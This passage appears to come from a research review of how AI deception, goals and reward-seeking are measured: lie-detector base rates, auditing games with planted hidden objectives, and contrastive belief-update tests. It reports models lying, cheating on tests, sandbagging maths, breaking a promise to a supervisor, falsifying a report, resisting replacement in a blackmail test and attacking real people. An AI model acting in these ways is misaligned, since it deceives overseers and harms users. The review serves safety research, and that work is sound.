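At the first threshold, the detector catches most of the deception, but 93% of its alarms are false because honest responses are much more common than deceptive ones. A stricter threshold makes alarms more reliable, but the detector then misses most of the deception. If only one response in 100,000 were deceptive, the detector would catch only two deceptive responses for every 100 false alarms, even at the strictest threshold in the table.

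Real scores can be less favourable than normally distributed ones. The probe for falsified claims in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold where 1% of neutral turns triggered it, it caught only 18.9% of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. The researchers replayed runs by Google's Gemini to GLM-4.7-Flash and applied the probe to GLM's activations, so it can detect signs of falsification in the text but has no access to what Gemini believed.

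### Why deception is hard to label

All these figures depend on labels. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a detector of strategic deception without examples known to be strategically deceptive, and that researchers don't yet have any they can be confident in. They describe three obstacles.

A misleading action may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators but probably doesn't intend to change what they believe, whereas a bluffing poker player does. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. Researchers could test this by changing what the other party knows and checking whether the model's behaviour adapts, but few datasets include such variations.

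The model may also be role-playing. In one test from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and voice. When the researchers asked who had probably written such prompts, the model often answered "an AI safety researcher", which is a sign of evaluation awareness. The insider-trading test has the same problem with role-playing, since it asks the model to act as a trading bot.

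Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even after being told that it could stop role-playing. When the prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it went back to saying it was Gemini. In the first case, Gemini may have sincerely accepted the new identity, so a dataset that labels its claim as a lie because it says it is Gemini in other contexts could be wrong.

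The usual labelling rules run into these obstacles. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that one part of Liars' Bench counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. Such a model could just be following instructions. Another part pressures the model by telling it that a correct answer would help someone cause harm. On an early version of this test, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, so it is doubtful that this reply was deceptive. The answer key also contains simple errors. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the later version's key, the model disagreed with it for 34% of the supposed lies.

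### Which remedies help?

The easiest way to reduce the problem is to look for knowing falsehoods (statements that the model believes are false) instead of deception, because this avoids having to judge intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained their probes mainly on cases where the answer contradicts a fact in the transcript, such as the output of a tool. Anyone can check these labels, although they are correct only if the model believed what it had read. Such a detector isn't meant to catch statements that are true but misleading. Smith and colleagues also object that role-play remains a problem, because it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood.

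A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead, which gives the clearest labels available. But examples chosen this way can't show whether a detector works when the reasoning doesn't mention the deception. They also favour detectors that read the reasoning. In the experiment by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the fine-tuned models, partly because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

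Training a model to deceive doesn't establish what it believes. It may learn to give false answers by reflex, or come to believe them. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. In their own models, they checked whether the intended belief affected other tasks. One model was supposed to believe the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "je suis allée" while still denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Their best models used the intended gender in 78% of such tests. This is much better evidence than a confession or a denial, but it is available only for beliefs that affect other tasks. Relying on it also limits the test to lies that researchers can already expose in some other way.

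When a deception detector disagrees with a label, it can be unclear which is wrong. The probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths and deny it. They argue that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked, and the score did rise to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but without an independent measure of belief, a researcher could explain away almost any failure this way.

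Smith and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector must provide useful information. The detector might only recognise which role a player has, so researchers would have to test it on variations of the game. Bluffing in a game is also close to role-play, so success would be only indirect evidence about deception outside games. Smith and colleagues are also optimistic about studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

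### Using a detector before the concept is settled

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector helps auditors find bad behaviour, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that a model is at least 95% likely not to have a certain goal. They consider this far out of reach.

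The weak hope doesn't require an agreed definition of deception, as long as someone can check the responses the detector flags. With the first threshold in the base-rate example, reviewers would read about 1% of all responses and could find 72% of the deception. If an agent claims to have run a test it never ran, reviewers can check the logs. Checking works much less well when a model says "I do not know the answer", because reviewers would need to know what the model believes, which is what the detector was supposed to tell them.

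A high reading from a deception detector can prompt investigators to look for other evidence, but a low reading is harder to use because it gives them nothing to follow up. Its value as reassurance depends on how often the detector misses strategic deception, which researchers can't estimate without examples they trust.

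## Goals, intentions and values: concepts without an accepted measure

Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker wants to achieve with it, and what a model wants matters for other safety questions too. Suppose the concept "shutdown" is active while a model reads its instructions. The model may expect the operator to shut it down, want to be shut down or want to prevent it, and it would act differently in each case. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. Each combines an attitude, such as belief or desire, with a proposition, such as "the operator will shut me down tonight".

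In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that interpretability research needs to identify a model's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a model could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents a war, it could believe that a war has started or have the goal of starting one.

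### Thought logging

Chalmers sets researchers a long-term challenge called thought logging, which is to build a system that lists an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a model that learns of a planned shutdown, part of the log might be:

- Belief (probability 0.9): the operator will shut me down tonight.
- Goal: the report is finished before then.
- Intention: skip the final check to save time.

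A log of active dictionary features for the same text might contain only "shutdown", "report" and "deadline".

Such a system needs rules for what an activation represents, and philosophers have proposed two main kinds. Under an information rule, an activation represents whatever it reliably correlates with, which is roughly what a probe tests. Under a use rule, what an activation represents depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour, which researchers can test by steering. Under the classic use rule for desires, a system wants whatever outcome its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true.

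Chalmers compares several existing methods with this aim. Probes can read propositions, such as whether a square on an Othello board holds a black piece, and interventions can confirm that the model uses them. But researchers have to choose each proposition in advance and know whether it is true. Propositional probes, which build propositions from names and attributes, relax the first requirement a little. The second is much harder to meet for goals, because researchers can't look up a model's goals the way they can check the state of a board.

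SAEs don't need a list of propositions in advance, so running one at every token would at least produce a log of features. Chalmers allows that a few features might stand for whole propositions, or for attitudes such as uncertainty, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature. A feature's label can also be ambiguous. A "sycophancy" feature might indicate that the model has the goal of flattering the user, or just that it is flattering the user.

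A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, which sometimes state goals and probabilities, so at its best it could serve as a log of the model's attitudes. However, it often omits important attitudes and gives false reasons for what the model does. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers's paper, come closer to what he describes, but their training doesn't check whether the model actually has the goals they mention.

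### Objections to thought logging

A model that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for any q, so a complete log of its attitudes would be infinite. Chalmers suggests recording only the most significant attitudes, or only the active ones, which a network holds in its activations. Inactive attitudes remain in the weights until something triggers them. An auditor may care most about these, because a model that would resist shutdown only after gaining control of its own servers might have no active goal about shutdown during a test.

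Another objection is that AI systems have no beliefs or desires, perhaps because they lack consciousness. Chalmers replies that researchers can define broader attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat has a goal, such as keeping a room at 70 degrees. This avoids the dispute, but it also makes finding a goal in a language model much less informative. For safety, it matters whether the model would pursue the goal in new situations and even when it conflicts with its other goals. Chalmers acknowledges that more work is needed to define exactly when a system has an attitude.

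Goedecke warns in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* that a sophisticated enough interpreter can find almost any concept in a model, even one the model doesn't have. For example, a mind-reader who knows German could find a pattern for verbs in the brain of someone who sees German words but can't read them. Natural language autoencoders already have this problem, and a thought logger probably would too.

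Goedecke would trust a pattern only if strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behaviour. For attitudes, the kind of change matters too. Strengthening a "shutdown" pattern might make a model write about shutdown whether the pattern represents an expectation, a wish or a fear. Offering the model an easy way to delay the shutdown would be more informative. If the pattern represents a wish to prevent shutdown, strengthening it should make the model accept the offer more often, and if it represents a wish for shutdown, less often.

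### Two goals with the same actions

Behaviour alone can't always separate what an agent wants from what it believes. An agent that walks away from a target may want something else, or it may want the target and be wrong about where it is. Even when its beliefs are correct, several goals can lead to the same actions.

Suppose a coding agent wants either working code or passing tests, and we consider both equally likely. On 1,000 tasks with reliable tests, both goals lead to the same code, so the probability that it wants working code is still 50%. Then it gets a task where a faulty test rejects correct code. An agent that wants working code reports the fault 90% of the time, and one that wants passing tests reports it 5% of the time. If the agent reports the fault, the probability that it wants working code rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.

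But the agent might want approval from whoever is checking its work, and report the fault because it suspects that the faulty test is a trap. If we had considered this goal as likely as each of the other two, and it also led to a report 90% of the time, the probability that the agent wants working code would be only 49%. Changing a condition therefore helps us distinguish only between goals that would lead to different actions under the new condition.

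*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that training has the same limitation. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets as much reward as one that has the goals its developers intended, so training can't penalise the difference.

### Goals and plans on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, while it moved through mazes. The model received a text map of up to 15 × 15 squares and chose one move at a time towards a marked goal.

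The researchers trained probes to identify what each square contained. On 11 × 11 maps, a small neural network probe got 75.7% of the squares right and a linear probe got 39.1%. The neural network probe's best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest maps. This shows that the model represents where the goal square is, but not that it represents the square as its own goal. A model asked only to describe the map would presumably represent the location too.

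Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the map they had decoded from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. But on an open grid, usually two of the four moves lead closer to the goal, so many mistakes would look optimal on the decoded map even if its errors were random. The real map also fitted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%).

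The search for plans used a decoder trained to predict the next ten moves all at once from the activations at three tokens, so that it couldn't use its own earlier guesses to work out later moves. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after the model had reasoned about its move, compared with 41.5% from activations before. Longer sequences were easier to predict from the activations before the reasoning, but even then the decoder got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

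Five random moves would all be right only 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves. But random guessing is a weak baseline. If the activations encoded only that the goal was below and to the right, a decoder could choose randomly between down and right, and on an open grid it would get all five moves right about 3% of the time. Much of the apparent evidence for a plan could therefore come from information about the goal's direction.

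The causal evidence is also weak. The researchers replaced activations with ones from maps where they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the map's tokens or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the map's tokens is close to giving the model a different map. Changing a single layer at the kind of tokens the probes read had no effect.

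In some mazes, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small example of ordinary training producing an unintended tendency that competes with the stated goal.

### Auditing a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal that was not stated in the prompt. They trained a model to exploit its reward system and keep this secret. Part of this training used invented documents about what earns high scores from reward models, the models that score answers in training. In this "auditing game", four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. The ground truth is unusually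 good because the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do.

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents play it repeatedly. A single agent found the goal in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The additional attempts alone might explain this increase, since four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success.

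Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to success. But Anthropic developed its agents on the same game, so the agents may do better on it than they would on a new model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, withholding information from users who might harm animals or trying to make users emotionally attached. Four models learned each behaviour, two from 40,000 documents describing it and two from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger one for the other.

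An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by having the model continue raw text outside the chat format, from many different prompts written by another language model. None of the tools that read or changed activations did as well. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models generated confessions to faults they didn't have.

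SAEs did help in some cases. The agent discovered one model's scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features, and 14 with activation oracles. But the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

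The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate by an average of 6.7 percentage points on the easier models and lowered it by 3.8 points on the harder ones.

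### Why planted goals may be different

A goal that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations. Goals that develop over a long training run may be more spread out. They could also be harder to describe, since nobody wrote them down beforehand. Researchers had to state each planted goal in a sentence to create the training data.

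It is also unclear whether the planted behaviours are goals. The researchers checked for them by giving the models suitable scenarios and scoring the responses. A model trained on conversations that encourage emotional attachment may want users to become attached, or it may only have learned to write that way. An auditor who names the behaviour wins in either case. The ground truth is therefore good evidence of what the researchers trained and how the model responds, but weaker evidence of what the model wants.

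### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, study reward-seeking, a motive that may arise in a model without anyone deliberately instilling it. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure this by changing the belief and observing whether the behaviour changes.

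The researchers fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present the belief as fact. The documents state what someone prefers but don't show any model acting on that preference, so the model can't just imitate an example. Stating the belief in the prompt would be unreliable, because the model might treat it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code that users would want.

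The researchers first tried changing the belief about only one party, which failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to follow EU law, so it adopted the style. A model whose goal is to please users could likewise copy the grader's preferences by assuming that users share them.

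In the final method, the documents set two parties against each other, and the researchers train two copies of the model with the preferences swapped. For a style such as double quotes, they calculate

Δ = logit p₁ − logit p₂, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here p₁ is how often the model uses double quotes when it believes the grader wants them and users want single quotes, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means that it follows the grader's preference more often than the users'.

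The researchers first tested the measure on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party every time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had moved towards users. That is plausible, but a test case with an uncertain label can't fully validate the measure, a problem that deception detectors also have.

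They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other parties. Its choices between users, leadership and EU law changed less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller, and sometimes uncertain, on programming exercises in an agentic environment.

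In another experiment, on honesty, the model could complete its task only by promising a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so and the Δ these rates imply.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
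| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87% is close to its rate before fine-tuning, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. It may already have assumed that the grader rewards finished tasks. The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second test, where success required falsifying a regulatory report.

Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests, and these provided an independent check. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward-seeking less strongly.

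The measure doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader. The model may want approval for its own sake, or it may want to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present, but they could lead to very different behaviour without one. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to get the documents to work reliably, so a Δ near zero on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't absorb the belief. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks.

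Some evidence also comes from activations. Højmark and colleagues describe findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's activations that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to cheat differently from other environments, and this difference grew during training. Steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This steering result is stronger causal evidence than the maze study provides. But a model could be aware of a grader without wanting its approval, since an honest model might also need to know how someone will check its work.

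### What each concept still needs

The table shows the closest existing measurements for six concepts that matter for alignment. The measurements for a model's values, its willingness to be corrected and its awareness of its own situation come from studies of narrower questions.

| Concept | Best existing reading | Ground truth available | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Audits of planted goals; probes for a goal's location | The training data or the prompt | Labels for goals that arise in ordinary training; evidence that the model uses what the probes read |
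| Long-range intentions | Decoding of upcoming moves in a maze | The moves the model later makes | Accuracy beyond a few steps; causal evidence; a way to tell a plan from a predictable habit |
| Reward-seeking | The contrastive measure of Højmark and colleagues | Models trained to please a known party or to cheat | Transfer to long tasks; a way to tell why the model wants reward |
| Values | Emotion vectors that predict preferences between activities; audits of planted values | The model's stated choices; the training data | A definition that separates values from habits; tests where values conflict |
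| Willingness to be corrected | Behaviour when someone threatens to replace the model | What the model does in a staged test | Labels for its motive; transfer to situations it believes are real |
| Awareness of its own situation | Probes and written descriptions that detect evaluation awareness | Whether the situation is in fact a test | Labels for what the model believes; readings for other facts, such as whether it is in training |

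Researchers measuring a model's awareness of its situation can easily establish the facts, but they can't use those facts as labels for the model's beliefs. Mythos 5, for example, may well have believed that the real people it attacked were simulated. If it did, a probe that correctly read its belief would look wrong when compared with the factual label "real".

A model may also have no stable values to measure. Chalmers suggests that a model whose answer to a factual question depends on the wording has no stable belief about the answer, only different judgements at different times. The same could be true of its preferences. If a model puts animal welfare first in one conversation and the user's convenience first in another, an average over both could describe a value that it doesn't hold in either.

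Staged tests of a model's willingness to be corrected are hard to interpret because the model may behave well because it recognises the test, as seems to have happened in the blackmail test. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could help to measure other dispositions that evaluation awareness makes hard to test. One copy of a model could learn from documents that graders reward accepting correction and developers want it to resist, and another copy could learn the reverse. A large difference between the copies would show that the model accepts correction mainly to please its grader. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because a model that accepts correction on principle and one that resists it for reasons unrelated to graders or developers would both ignore the documents.
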